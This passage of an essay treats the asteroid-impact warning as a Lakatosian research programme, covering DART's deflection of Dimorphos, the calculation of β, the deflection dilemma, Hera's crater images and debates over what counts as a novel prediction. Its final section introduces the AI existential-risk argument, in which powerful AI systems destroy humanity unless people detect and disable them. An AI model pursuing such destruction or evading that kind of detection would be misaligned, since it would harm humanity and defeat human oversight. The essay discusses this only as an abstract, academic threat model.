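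These forecasts are novel predictions in Lakatos's sense. They are also risky, because an error of an hour would have meant an explosion over a different part of the world, or none at all. They partly solve the problem that only a disaster could confirm the warning, because harmless and dangerous asteroids follow the same laws of motion. But they looked only hours ahead, and defending against a large asteroid would require forecasts made decades ahead. Over that time, a small push from sunlight, which depends on an asteroid's spin and surface, can noticeably shift its path.

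Astronomers can check longer-range forecasts against asteroids that miss Earth. When Apophis passes Earth in April 2029, it should come closer than many communications satellites, and people in parts of Europe and Africa should be able to see it without a telescope.

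## Can deflecting an asteroid be tested before it is needed?

The fifth auxiliary claim is that engineers can deflect an asteroid that is on course to hit the Earth. If they act early enough, a very small push will do. Slowing an asteroid slightly drops it into a smaller orbit around the Sun, so it completes each lap sooner and gets further ahead of its old schedule. On a roughly circular orbit, changing the speed *v* by Δ*v* changes the period by a fraction 3Δ*v*/*v*. After a time *t*, the asteroid is therefore away from its old position by about

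*d* = 3 Δ*v* *t*

An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move by at least one Earth radius, or 6,371 kilometres, to miss. This takes a change in speed of 3.4 millimetres per second if the asteroid is deflected 20 years (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds) before impact, and ten times as much if it is deflected two years before.

In the 1990s engineers had two main ideas for pushing an asteroid off course. One was to hit it with a spacecraft, called a kinetic impactor. The other was to explode a nuclear device beside it and vaporise part of its surface, so that the escaping vapour would push the rest the other way. But nobody knew how a real asteroid would respond. It might absorb the blow, throw out debris that added to the push, or break into pieces that were still heading for the Earth.

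### The dispute over testing

The astronomers at Erice had opposed Edward Teller's plan to test deflection with nuclear explosions, but its premise was reasonable because asteroids range from solid metal to loose rubble and an emergency would leave little time to learn the difference. In 1994 Robert Park, Lori Garver and Terry Dawson questioned whether any government would maintain a standing defence against something that might not happen for thousands of years. They cited an anti-missile base near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which the United States had shut down within months of completing it.

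The US Air Force came closer to running a test, which would not have used explosives. A small military spacecraft called Clementine mapped the Moon in 1994, but a software fault used up its fuel before it could visit an asteroid. Its planned successor, Clementine 2, would have flown past several asteroids and fired a small probe into each. In October 1997 President Clinton struck the mission's $30 million from the defence budget. His officials regarded it as a test of technology for space-based missile defence, which a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union restricted. They had some reason to, because a probe that can find and hit an asteroid at several kilometres per second has much in common with a missile interceptor. The probes would have been too light to shift their targets measurably, so the mission would have tested aiming but not deflection.

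Also in 1994, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, a radar astronomer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, developed Sagan's warning that anyone able to deflect asteroids could also aim them at the Earth. Their argument, now known as the deflection dilemma, is that large impacts are so rare that people might be more likely to misuse the technology in a given century than to need it. On current figures, the natural chance of an impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid was about 1 in 6,400 per century before any search. If the chance of someone deliberately causing one is higher than that, having the technology makes the world more dangerous. Sagan and Ostro worried that it might be, given the dictators of the twentieth century.

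An aggressor would also have plenty of asteroids to choose from, because asteroids pass within ten Earth radii about 70 times as often as they hit the Earth. The ratio would be 100 based on area alone, but the Earth's gravity pulls in some near misses. Sagan and Ostro therefore wanted astronomers to continue the search and leave deflection until they found an asteroid that threatened the Earth.

Progress in the search has strengthened their argument in one way and weakened it in another. The estimated natural risk from kilometre-wide asteroids has fallen to about a twentieth of what it was, so a much smaller chance of misuse would now outweigh it. But tampering has become easier to notice, because astronomers would see a catalogued asteroid leave its predicted path. They might then have years to push it back.

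Critics of the argument reply that an asteroid would make a poor weapon. It would take years to arrive, while any state capable of redirecting one could already build missiles that arrive within an hour. Aiming an asteroid at the Earth is also harder than deflecting one, because a defender can push too hard and still succeed. Suppose an asteroid will pass 100,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, and an aggressor can predict its response to a push only to within 20%. The asteroid would probably miss, because the error is 20,000 kilometres, about three Earth radii.

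These replies are good but not conclusive. An aggressor could correct the asteroid's course with further pushes, and a leader willing to destroy everyone would not care that the weapon was slow and indiscriminate. The dilemma is most serious for methods that can move a large asteroid a long way, which small kinetic impactors cannot do.

### Why NASA chose a moonlet

In 2005 NASA's Deep Impact mission drove a 370-kilogram projectile into the comet Tempel 1, but the comet is several kilometres wide, so its speed changed far too little to measure. At about the same time, the European Space Agency (ESA) was studying Don Quijote, a proposal by the Italian mathematician Andrea Milani in which one spacecraft would hit an asteroid while another watched from nearby. ESA never flew the mission, partly because two spacecraft were expensive.

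Andrew Cheng, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, suggested a cheaper test: hit the smaller member of a pair of asteroids and measure the result with telescopes on Earth. NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) did this by hitting Dimorphos, a 151-metre-wide moonlet of the 730-metre-wide asteroid Didymos. The two were about 1.2 kilometres apart, and Dimorphos orbited Didymos once every 11 hours and 55 minutes.

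Didymos and its moonlet Dimorphos travel around the Sun at tens of kilometres per second, so a change of a few millimetres per second would be hard to detect in that motion. But Dimorphos moved around Didymos at less than 20 centimetres per second, which made a measurable deflection "straightforward", according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Hera*. Seen from Earth, Dimorphos passes in front of Didymos and then behind it, and the pair dims slightly each time. If the orbit becomes ten minutes shorter, the dips come about a further 20 minutes early each day, and astronomers can notice this within days.

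The choice also made the test safe. The pair was 11 million kilometres away and not on course to hit the Earth. DART would hit Dimorphos nearly head-on and slow it down, so the moonlet would move into a tighter orbit around Didymos. Any effect on the pair's path around the Sun would be tiny, because Didymos has roughly a hundred times the mass of its moonlet.

### The impact on 26 September 2022

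DART steered itself for the last four hours of its approach to Dimorphos and struck within 25 metres of the centre of the moonlet's visible face. Its mass at impact was about 579 kilograms, and *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) gives its speed as 6.1449 kilometres per second. LICIACube, a small Italian spacecraft that had travelled with DART, flew past about 168 seconds after the impact and photographed the debris.

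NASA had defined success in advance as a change of at least 73 seconds in the orbital period, as Starr (2026) reports in *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater*. A hit would easily meet this benchmark, because the period would have changed by about ten minutes even if the impact had thrown out no debris. The benchmark therefore tested whether NASA could hit the asteroid and whether astronomers could measure the result, but it hardly tested theories of how asteroids respond to an impact.

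Modellers had made a more demanding forecast of the momentum enhancement factor, β, which is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. β is 1 if the asteroid simply absorbs the spacecraft, and higher if debris flies back towards where the spacecraft came from, because the recoil adds to the push. *Effects of impact and target parameters* (2022), published just before the impact, predicted a β between 1 and 5, which corresponds to a period change of roughly 10 to 50 minutes for a moonlet with a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre.

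Telescopes and radar showed that the period had shortened by 33 minutes, give or take one. ESA's *Glimpses of Hera's target asteroids inspire new science* (2024) placed this "at the upper end of predictions", but in a statement of November 2026 ESA called the change "much greater than predicted". The later description is misleading, since 33 minutes is well within the range the modellers had published. But that range was so wide that the result did little to test their models.

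### How β depends on the moonlet's mass

The change in speed follows from the change in period. Dimorphos travelled a circle with a radius of 1,200 metres in 42,900 seconds, at about 0.176 metres per second. The period fell by 33 minutes out of 715, or 4.6%, and the speed changes by a third of that fraction:

Δ*v* = 0.176 × 0.046 / 3 = 0.0027 metres per second

Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023) calculated this more carefully in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*. They ran 100,000 simulations that varied the shapes of the two asteroids, the distance between them and the direction of the debris, and obtained 2.70 ± 0.10 millimetres per second.

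To find β, one also needs the mass of Dimorphos, *M*. If *m* is the spacecraft's mass and *U* its speed, and everything happens along one line, then

*M* Δ*v* = β *m* *U*

DART had a mass of 579 kilograms and hit at 6,145 metres per second, so it carried 3.56 million kilogram-metres per second of momentum. If the asteroid is treated as a sphere 151 metres wide, its volume is 1.80 million cubic metres, and at a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre its mass is 4.33 billion kilograms. Without the extra push from debris, the impact would have changed the asteroid's speed by 3.56 million divided by 4.33 billion, or 0.82 millimetres per second. The actual change was 2.70 millimetres per second, which makes β, the ratio of the actual change to the change without debris, about 3.3.

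Cheng and colleagues obtained 3.61 for the same density. The debris left at an angle to the moonlet's orbit, so part of its recoil pushed Dimorphos sideways. Their calculation includes that part, although it hardly affected the period.

However, nobody had measured the moonlet's density, so Cheng and colleagues used the estimated average for the pair, 2,400 kg/m³, and also considered values from 1,500 to 3,300 kg/m³. A denser moonlet would be heavier and need a larger push to produce the same change in speed, so β rises with the assumed density.

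| Density (kg/m³) | Mass (billion kg) | β along one line | β from Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2,400 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 3,300 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

DART therefore measured the change in speed to within 4%, but left β uncertain by more than a factor of two. The debris probably added more momentum than the spacecraft did, because β is above 2 in nearly all the simulations. In 2025, *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* still gave a range of 2.2 to 4.9, with the next improvement expected from Hera, the ESA spacecraft then on its way to inspect the result.

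### The debris and the orbit around the Sun

Before Hera arrived, researchers tried to estimate the recoil from the debris. *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination* (Luinstra, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which Tony Farnham and colleagues tracked 104 boulders in LICIACube's images. The boulders were 20 centimetres to 3.6 metres across and left at up to 52 metres per second. About 70% of them were in one cluster, probably fragments of a large boulder that one of DART's solar panels hit just before the main body of the spacecraft struck. The cluster flew off sideways, and its recoil probably tilted the moonlet's orbit slightly. The tilt is too small to measure from Earth, but Hera should be able to detect it.

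Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, simulated the whole debris cloud. They looked for a combination of particle sizes, speeds and directions that would reproduce the images from LICIACube and from the Hubble Space Telescope, which followed the debris for weeks. They then added up the momentum of all the particles and got a β of 2.13 ± 0.19, without assuming a mass for Dimorphos. From this and the measured deflection, they calculated Dimorphos's density as about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre, with an uncertainty of roughly 10%.

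This prediction falls just below the range that Cheng and colleagues considered, and it would give Dimorphos a mass of about 2.6 billion kilograms. The reconstruction is wrong if Hera measures a mass of 4.3 billion kilograms.

The brightest debris did not carry all the momentum, which is a reason for caution. In one representative simulation, particles less than 3 centimetres in radius accounted for 96% of the area that scatters sunlight but only 59% of the extra push. Larger pieces supplied the other 41%. Speed mattered more than size, as debris launched at over a metre per second made up 4% of the ejected mass but provided 71% of the extra push. Pieces over 10 centimetres in radius carried a little more than a quarter of DART's momentum. Their momentum along the orbit roughly agrees with the estimate from LICIACube's images, but their sideways momentum does not, possibly because LICIACube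 missed boulders that flew the other way.

In March 2026, NASA announced that DART had also changed the pair's orbit around the Sun, as Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid* recounts. The pair's speed changed by only about a hundredth of a millimetre per second, but a real defence would need this kind of change, because an asteroid on course to hit the Earth will miss only if its path around the Sun changes.

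For the pair as a whole, β counts only the debris that escaped the gravity of both asteroids. Song and colleagues cite a published value of 2.0 ± 0.3, based on measurements of the pair's position in the sky, and their own simulations give 2.04 ± 0.19. The measured value doesn't depend on an estimate of the moonlet's mass, because astronomers know the pair's combined mass from how fast the two asteroids circle each other. The agreement makes a β near 2 more plausible than the 3.6 often associated with DART. A β of 2 is still useful because it doubles the spacecraft's effect.

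### What Hera found

Hera reached Didymos and its moonlet Dimorphos in autumn 2026, and ESA released the first close images of Dimorphos on 25 November. *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (YubaNet, 2026), a reprint of ESA's statement, describes a crater that spans the width of the moonlet and has flattened the side DART struck. Elsewhere, the boulder fields look much as they did in DART's images. Dimorphos is tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the pair.

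Researchers had disagreed about what Hera would find. *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact* (*Nature Astronomy*, 2024) simulated the collision and found the best match with a very weak body, whose grains stick together with a strength of less than a few pascals. (A sheet of office paper on a table presses on it with a little under one pascal.) In those simulations the impact reshaped and resurfaced the whole moonlet, so Hera might not find a well-defined crater. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) went further and reported that there would probably be no crater at all.

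DART left a crater on Dimorphos, but most of the surface seems not to have changed. Patrick Michel, Hera's principal investigator, said that scientists had debated whether the asteroid had gained a crater, changed shape or stayed the same, and that the answer was "all three at once". That overstates the forecasts' success, because the prediction that the impact would resurface the whole asteroid failed. The simulations may still have been right that Dimorphos is weak, since the impact would probably have left a much smaller crater in strong rock. Michael Küppers, ESA's mission scientist, told Reuters that the struck side looks as if part of the asteroid had been cut off. In The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*, he says it is surprising to see so large a crater together with an unchanged far side.

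Astronomers at Ondřejov, in the Czech Republic, made a more accurate forecast. They had predicted that the two asteroids would be moving chaotically, according to ČT24's *Zkouška planetární obrany zanechala v asteroidu kráter jako stadion*, and Hera's images confirmed it.

The early images are coarse. Those from 3 November have a resolution of about 3 metres per pixel (Military Aerospace, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, 2026), so Dimorphos is only about 50 pixels wide. Researchers have not yet used terrain models to measure the crater's dimensions or the moonlet's new shape.

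The most important missing measurement is the mass of Dimorphos, which would determine β. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), ESA planned to bring Hera to about 13 kilometres from the pair in December 2026 and to release two shoebox-sized spacecraft, Juventas and Milani, in January 2027. Juventas will make the first radar observations of an asteroid's interior, and Milani, named after the man who proposed Don Quijote, will study the surface and dust.

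### Larger asteroids and nuclear explosions

DART tested one method on one loose pile of rubble about 150 metres wide. A solid or metallic asteroid might throw out less debris, which would give a β closer to 1. Until a spacecraft hits a different kind of asteroid, engineers have to rely on laboratory experiments and simulations to predict how one would respond.

The result also indicates how much warning a defence would need. If Dimorphos had been heading for the Earth, a velocity change of 2.7 millimetres per second would have taken about 25 years to move it by one Earth radius. A heavier or faster spacecraft could shorten that time, but a harder impact might break up a weak asteroid. DART released energy equivalent to less than 3 tonnes of TNT but still left a crater across the whole width of its target. Several moderate impacts might therefore be safer than a single powerful one.

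A kinetic impactor is much less promising against the asteroids that first worried astronomers. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density. Changing its speed by 3.4 millimetres per second, which would be enough to deflect it with 20 years' warning, would take about 360 spacecraft like DART, assuming the same β. The National Academies' 2010 report described nuclear explosions as the only practical option for large asteroids, and for somewhat smaller ones discovered late.

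Nobody has tried a nuclear deflection in space. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests there, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to station nuclear weapons there. But scientists can test parts of the method on the ground. In 2024 Nathan Moore and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories fired intense pulses of X-rays, similar to those from a nuclear explosion, at pieces of silica about a centimetre wide. The surface vaporised and pushed the samples away at about 70 metres per second, as the theory predicted. However, the samples were solid and uniform, while an asteroid may be a heap of boulders with a lot of empty space between them.

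Teller was therefore right that an experiment on a real asteroid could teach researchers things their models had missed. The astronomers who opposed him were also right that a useful first experiment didn't need a nuclear weapon. A nuclear test would be harder to justify now than DART was. Sagan and Ostro's objection applies most strongly to nuclear deflection, which would mainly be useful against large asteroids. Astronomers have already found nearly all of those and ruled them out as a threat for the next century.

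## Was this a progressive research programme, and what made it possible?

The record on deflection is incomplete because Hera has yet to measure the mass of Dimorphos, but there is enough evidence to judge the whole programme by Lakatos's standard. He called a programme progressive if its revisions led to novel predictions and observers confirmed some of them. The table lists one important prediction for each auxiliary claim.

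| Claim | Prediction | What could have gone wrong | Outcome | Novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past impacts left recognisable traces | Rocks formed on land at the end of the Cretaceous have excess iridium | No excess, if ocean chemistry had concentrated the metal | Large excess in New Mexico (1981) | Yes |
| Researchers can calculate the impact rate | Asteroid counts and lunar craters give similar rates | Rates that differ many times over | Rough agreement, but more 10-metre impacts than the asteroid model allows | Hardly; mostly measurement |
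| They can estimate the damage | Comet fragments over a kilometre wide throw up fireballs visible beyond Jupiter's edge | No fireballs | Plumes about 3,000 km high (1994) | Yes, for the plume only |
| Astronomers can forecast a single impact | 2008 TC3 explodes over northern Sudan at about 02:46 | An explosion elsewhere, or none | Northern Sudan, within a minute | Yes |
| Engineers can deflect an asteroid | DART shortens the moonlet's orbit by roughly 10 to 50 minutes | A miss, or a change outside that range | 33 minutes (2022) | Yes, but the range was wide |

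By this standard the programme was progressive. Observers confirmed novel predictions about traces, plumes, single impacts and deflection. Work on the impact rate was mostly measurement, but the model behind it led to a novel prediction about how certain asteroids spin, and astronomers confirmed that prediction in 2023.

Some of these successes support the programme less than others. The iridium on land is the strongest, because a rival explanation implied that there would be none. The Sandia group's prediction of fireballs over Jupiter was a weaker test, because the group could have blamed small fragments if none had appeared. The forecast for 2008 TC3 resembles one of Lakatos's favourite examples, Edmond Halley's prediction that his comet would return. When Halley used Newton's mechanics to make that prediction, Descartes's theory of the planets was still a rival. By 2008 astronomers had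 relied on Newton's mechanics for centuries, so the explosion over Sudan tested their measurements and software more than any law of motion.

### What counts as novel

Philosophers disagree about what makes a prediction novel, and *The Paradox of Predictivism* distinguishes three accounts. In 1970 Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory was new. In 1973 Elie Zahar allowed known facts to count, as long as the theory had not been built to fit them. A year later Alan Musgrave counted a fact as novel if the theory's best rival did not predict it.

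Lakatos came to accept Zahar's amendment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for decades, so on the original definition, explaining it would not have counted in favour of Einstein's theory.

The crater at Chicxulub raises the same difficulty. Chapman writes that Mexican oil geologists noticed a geophysical anomaly there in the 1950s, long before the Alvarez team predicted a crater. The anomaly was arguably an old fact on Lakatos's first definition. The crater was novel on Zahar's definition, because the team had not used it to build their hypothesis, and on Musgrave's, because the volcanic explanations gave no reason to expect an impact crater of the right age in Yucatán. The iridium on land was novel on all three definitions. The iridium at Gubbio fails Zahar's test because the team proposed the hypothesis to explain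 it.

Zahar's account makes the evidence depend on the researchers' biographies, which many philosophers dislike. Even if someone found a letter proving that Luis Alvarez had heard of the Yucatán anomaly in 1979, the crater would be just as good a sign of an impact. Novelty is perhaps better understood as a check on whether researchers have tailored a theory to the facts than as a reason to give a fact extra weight.

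Zahar also distinguished ways a repair to a theory can be bad, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains. A repair may have no new testable consequences, or it may have some that nobody has confirmed. Alvarez's suggestion that an iridium-poor comet caused the Permian–Triassic extinction comes close to the first kind. The proposal that break-ups near the Earth explain the excess of 10-metre impacts is so far of the second kind. Havstad and Smith accept such failures in a programme as long as some of its predictions keep proving correct.

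### Revisions that made the danger smaller

Several revisions lowered the estimated risk. In 1998 Chapman described the statistical assessment of the near-Earth population as "robust by 1990", but the estimated number of kilometre-wide asteroids has since fallen by more than half. Morrison and colleagues' 1993 figures gave a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of an impact above their nominal threshold, while the current rate implies about 1 in 17,000. If astronomers have found 95% of the asteroids of that size and ruled out an impact by any of them in the coming century, the chance for that century is about 1 in 340,000, excluding comets.

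So the estimate is nearly seventy times lower than in 1993. Correcting the rate lowered it by a factor of about 3.4, and the search lowered it by a further factor of 20. Modellers also lowered their estimates of how far tsunamis would reach, and the astronomers at Los Alamos rejected the claim that four-metre asteroids kill hundreds of people a year.

Other revisions made the hazard look worse. Boslough and Crawford's lower estimate of Tunguska's energy implies that such explosions happen more often, and Dai and Timmermann's simulations suggest that asteroids well under a kilometre wide could cool the whole planet. Still, researchers who needed public money for telescopes repeatedly published figures that made their subject less alarming. This is better evidence that their claims were open to correction than a series of upward revisions would have been.

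### Was it only measurement?

A critic could accept these verdicts and still see no need for Lakatos's framework. On this view, astronomers counted asteroids, dated rocks and fitted orbits, and people should believe the results because the measurements were good, whether or not anyone had predicted them.

This is largely right for the asteroid count. Some philosophers have held that data cannot support a hypothesis built to fit them, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Popper and Lakatos, among others. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn containing black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black. The best estimate is then that 30% of the tickets are black, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The data support this estimate very well,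 even though it was derived from them.

Astronomers estimate the number of near-Earth asteroids in much the same way. They get little credit for this under Lakatos's test, which is a defect in the test when the aim is to know how often asteroids hit Earth.

But Howson's inference works because every ticket has the same chance of being drawn. Telescopes are more likely to detect some asteroids than others, so Nesvorný and colleagues had to model orbits, brightness and detection, and their model could have been wrong. The confirmed prediction about spins gave them a reason to trust the model that another year of counting asteroids might not have given them.

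Measurement alone also doesn't explain why researchers chose to measure one thing rather than another. Schindler reports in *Beyond footnotes* that this was one of Lakatos's complaints about inductivism, the view that science generalises from established facts. Iridium in New Mexico was interesting because only one of two explanations of the clay at Gubbio predicted it.

The economist John Maynard Keynes went further than this critic and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought theories whose predictions succeed seem better only because the people who proposed them usually had other grounds for doing so. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests a reason to disagree. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, including heads on the last toss, and gets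 the first 99 right. Only the second person gives any reason to think they have a reliable method, since a guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

For a hazard, it matters a great deal how reliable the method is, because astronomers will have to apply it to asteroids not yet discovered. If they had fitted an orbit to 2008 TC3 only after it exploded, they would have learned where it came from but much less about whether they could forecast the next impact.

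### Was the core ever at risk?

By the 1970s hardly anyone could deny that bodies strike planets, small ones more often than large ones, so the programme seems to have had little chance of failing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programme whose theories are all falsifiable may still fall short as "a tired purveyor of old and boring truths".

A Lakatosian can reply that a hard core isn't supposed to be exposed to refutation, since adherents protect it and test the belt around it. But someone could defend any dogma that way. Allan suggests a better reason for keeping a core: changing it would make things harder to explain. Newton's followers understood why gravity should weaken with the square of the distance, because the surface area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. They would have had no such explanation for a different exponent chosen to fit one planet's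 orbit. Likewise, someone who accepted that impacts made the Moon's craters but denied that bodies still hit the Earth would have had to explain why a process billions of years old had recently stopped, and why Tunguska was an exception.

The objection also misses part of the core, the claim that a large enough impact would cause a global catastrophe. The clay layer from the end of the Cretaceous established this for an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide, which no crater on the Moon could have done. The claim is still unsettled for asteroids closer to a kilometre wide, which matter more to the warning because they hit far more often.

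The critic has a point about the census. Havstad and Smith allow for research that is static, neither progressing nor degenerating, and they warn against calling it unscientific. Much of the search was static in this sense, although it removed most of the estimated risk from large asteroids.

### Is the sequence a product of hindsight?

Researchers did not work on traces, rates, damage, forecasts and deflection in that order, though these look like the stages of a plan. Watson estimated an impact rate in 1941, and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a deflection in 1967, thirteen years before the Alvarez team tied an impact to an extinction.

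That team did not begin with an impact in mind either. According to Lateral Magazine's *A catastrophic hypothesis*, Luis Alvarez wanted to publish the supernova explanation right away, but Walter was sceptical, and a retest of the samples counted against it. An impact still seemed likely to cause only local extinctions, until Luis remembered reading about the dust from Krakatoa.

Historians have accused Lakatos himself of tidying up the past. He had suggested telling the rational version of events in the text and using footnotes to show where actual history "misbehaved". Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, called the result "philosophy fabricating examples". Lakatos later described the suggestion as an unsuccessful joke, but Schindler finds that he had followed it at least once. Lakatos wrote that the chemist William Prout knew chlorine's atomic weight was 35.5 and still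 insisted it should be 36, but admitted in a footnote that Prout never knew the true figure. Schindler considers this a minor distortion and argues that one can reconstruct the logic of a scientific choice without changing any facts.

Dimitrakos recounts in *Kuhn's Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality* that Kuhn advised historians to set their expectations aside before they begin, though he conceded that nobody can do so entirely. For asteroids, following this advice means including events that Lakatos would have left to external history. De Laubenfels thought that American scientists would have taken impacts seriously if the Tunguska explosion had happened in the United States, and Perkins thinks he was on the right track. The search budget rose tenfold after 2009, largely because of a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. Such circumstances help explain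 when researchers did the work and who paid for it, but they don't affect whether there was iridium in New Mexico. *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered* reasonably concludes that a history of science should attend to both the theories and the people.

Following Lakatos, Schindler prefers whichever account of scientific method makes more of the historical facts look rational, without expecting it to cover them all. By this standard, Lakatos's own account does well on the Alvarez hypothesis, where researchers looked for evidence on which rival theories disagreed, but badly on the years from 1981 to 1998, when an unfinished report, the giggle factor and a comet affected the search more than any anomaly did.

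The verdict is also provisional, because later results can change how a programme looks in hindsight. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that research attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large rises in scores between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme then did better than its hereditarian rival. The asteroid programme has a longer record, but the excess of 10-metre impacts could still force a larger revision than researchers now expect.

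Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, also objected that funders who drop every degenerating programme will end some that would have recovered. But if calling a programme degenerating gives funders no advice, it is hard to see what use the verdict is. Lakatos answered that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise anyone. So in 1990, when astronomers had found fewer than a tenth of the large asteroids, Congress could not have used his theory to decide whether to pay for a search.

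### Seven conditions

The scientists who worked on the hazard were capable and persistent, but seven unusual advantages also helped them turn the warning into measurable claims.

1. Small events obey the same laws as large ones. De Laubenfels could move from Tunguska to the dinosaurs by supposing "a larger event of exactly the same kind". Chapman notes that the power law for cosmic debris has no upper cut-off, which he contrasts with other natural hazards. The match is imperfect, so researchers still needed models to get from Chelyabinsk to a kilometre-wide asteroid.

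2. Harmless objects carry information about harmful ones. Nearly every asteroid in the catalogue will miss the Earth for the next century, yet each helps astronomers estimate how many remain undiscovered. Those that broke up harmlessly over Sudan, Botswana, France and Germany tested the methods that astronomers would use on a dangerous one.

3. Past events left an archive. Geologists had the boundary clay, and the Moon's craters let researchers check a rate without worrying that their own existence had biased the sample.

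4. What people say about asteroids doesn't move them. In December 1989 a news agency in China mistranslated an American story and announced that an asteroid was about to hit the country. The report led the national evening news and caused panic in some places, according to American press accounts that Chapman cites, but it altered no orbit. Astronomers can publish a forecast without making it less accurate, unless someone launches a spacecraft in response, and they can calculate the effect of that too.

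5. The instruments and the theory already existed. Nobody had found an asteroid before 1801, or one that crosses the Earth's orbit before 1932, so a warning in 1800 would have had no objects to count. By 1980 astronomers had electronic detectors and three centuries of celestial mechanics. They borrowed much of the rest, including the ages of lunar rocks from Apollo and simulations from a weapons laboratory.

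6. A safe test was available. DART could try out deflection on an asteroid that threatened nobody.

7. A public body set a numerical target, which let outsiders see how far the search had got.

### Which conditions were necessary?

We cannot tell from a single case whether any of these conditions was necessary, but we can narrow the possibilities by looking at what happened to two ideas connected with the hazard that met only some of them.

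Nemesis, the supposed companion star, had few of these advantages. There was at most one such star, so astronomers had no smaller or harmless versions to study. Nobody could stage a test, and no government set a target for finding it. The idea still received a clear answer. According to Science News' *Nemesis* (2011), the magazine reported on papers suggesting that the idea might be "pretty well shot" just two months after introducing it to readers.

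In *Nemesis reconsidered*, Melott and Bambach (2010) found the fossil record too regular for such a star. The record they used covered 500 million years, twice as long as anyone else had studied, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Death of Nemesis* (2010). The WISE satellite's search, which covered hundreds of millions of objects, also failed to find the star (Penn State, *WISE satellite finds no evidence for Planet X*).

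Researchers could test the Nemesis hypothesis fairly because they had a fossil archive, a theory of orbits and a telescope, and because a star's behaviour does not depend on what anyone writes about it. The archive was not essential, since the infrared search alone was enough to reject the star. So a claim can be measurable without small events, harmless examples, a safe test or a public target, and it can be measurable and still be false, as this one was.

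By contrast, nobody has tested the claim that an impact would bring down civilisation, although NASA's committees have considered it since 1981 and Morrison's committee based the first search target on an estimate of how large such an impact would have to be. Researchers have no accepted theory of how a society collapses after a failed harvest, so they don't know which measurements would settle the question.

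People also react to forecasts of famine. If a study showed that grain exporters would stop exports after an impact, importing countries might build up stocks, and the study would then be out of date. Chapman regarded the orbits as the easy part and saw the major uncertainties in how individuals, societies and institutions would respond to a prediction.

Both contrasts fit the view that the programme needed adequate theory and instruments. Forecasts that hold for decades were probably possible only because asteroids don't respond to what people say about them, though measurement may not always require this. Social scientists can measure things that react to being studied, but the results may go out of date.

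The public target sped up measurement but was not necessary for it. The Alvarez team found iridium without one, and astronomers had been counting asteroids for years before Congress took an interest. But at the discovery rate of the early 1990s, the census of large asteroids would have taken more than a century, so most of the claims would have gone unmeasured even though they were measurable.

The remaining four conditions all gave researchers something to observe in place of the catastrophe: a smaller event, a harmless object, an ancient impact or a staged collision. A hazard warning needs such a substitute because nobody can observe a disaster that hasn't happened, whereas astronomers could look directly for the star Nemesis. No single substitute was necessary for the whole programme. The Alvarez hypothesis depended on the archive, the impact rate on harmless asteroids and old craters,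 damage estimates mostly on smaller explosions, and deflection on DART's staged collision. If DART had never flown, the first four claims would stand as they do now.

Each claim needed at least one substitute that resembled the catastrophe closely enough. The nearest substitute for the collapse of civilisation is the famine that followed the eruption of Tambora, but the resemblance is too weak to settle that claim.

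## Which claims in the AI risk case can be measured today?

The case for AI existential risk also depends on a catastrophe that researchers cannot produce in an experiment. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case to two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The paper defines "extremely powerful" systems as those capable of threatening humanity's survival, whether or not they are smarter than every human. Millions of systems with roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

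They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives. Other writers count such a future as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

The three philosophers then ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or governments could ban the research. If powerful systems do appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy anyone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability is

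*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

where each *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, *P* is about 6%. To get *P* below one in a thousand with four equal chances, each would have to be below 18%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk has to be unreasonably confident in some of the safeguards.

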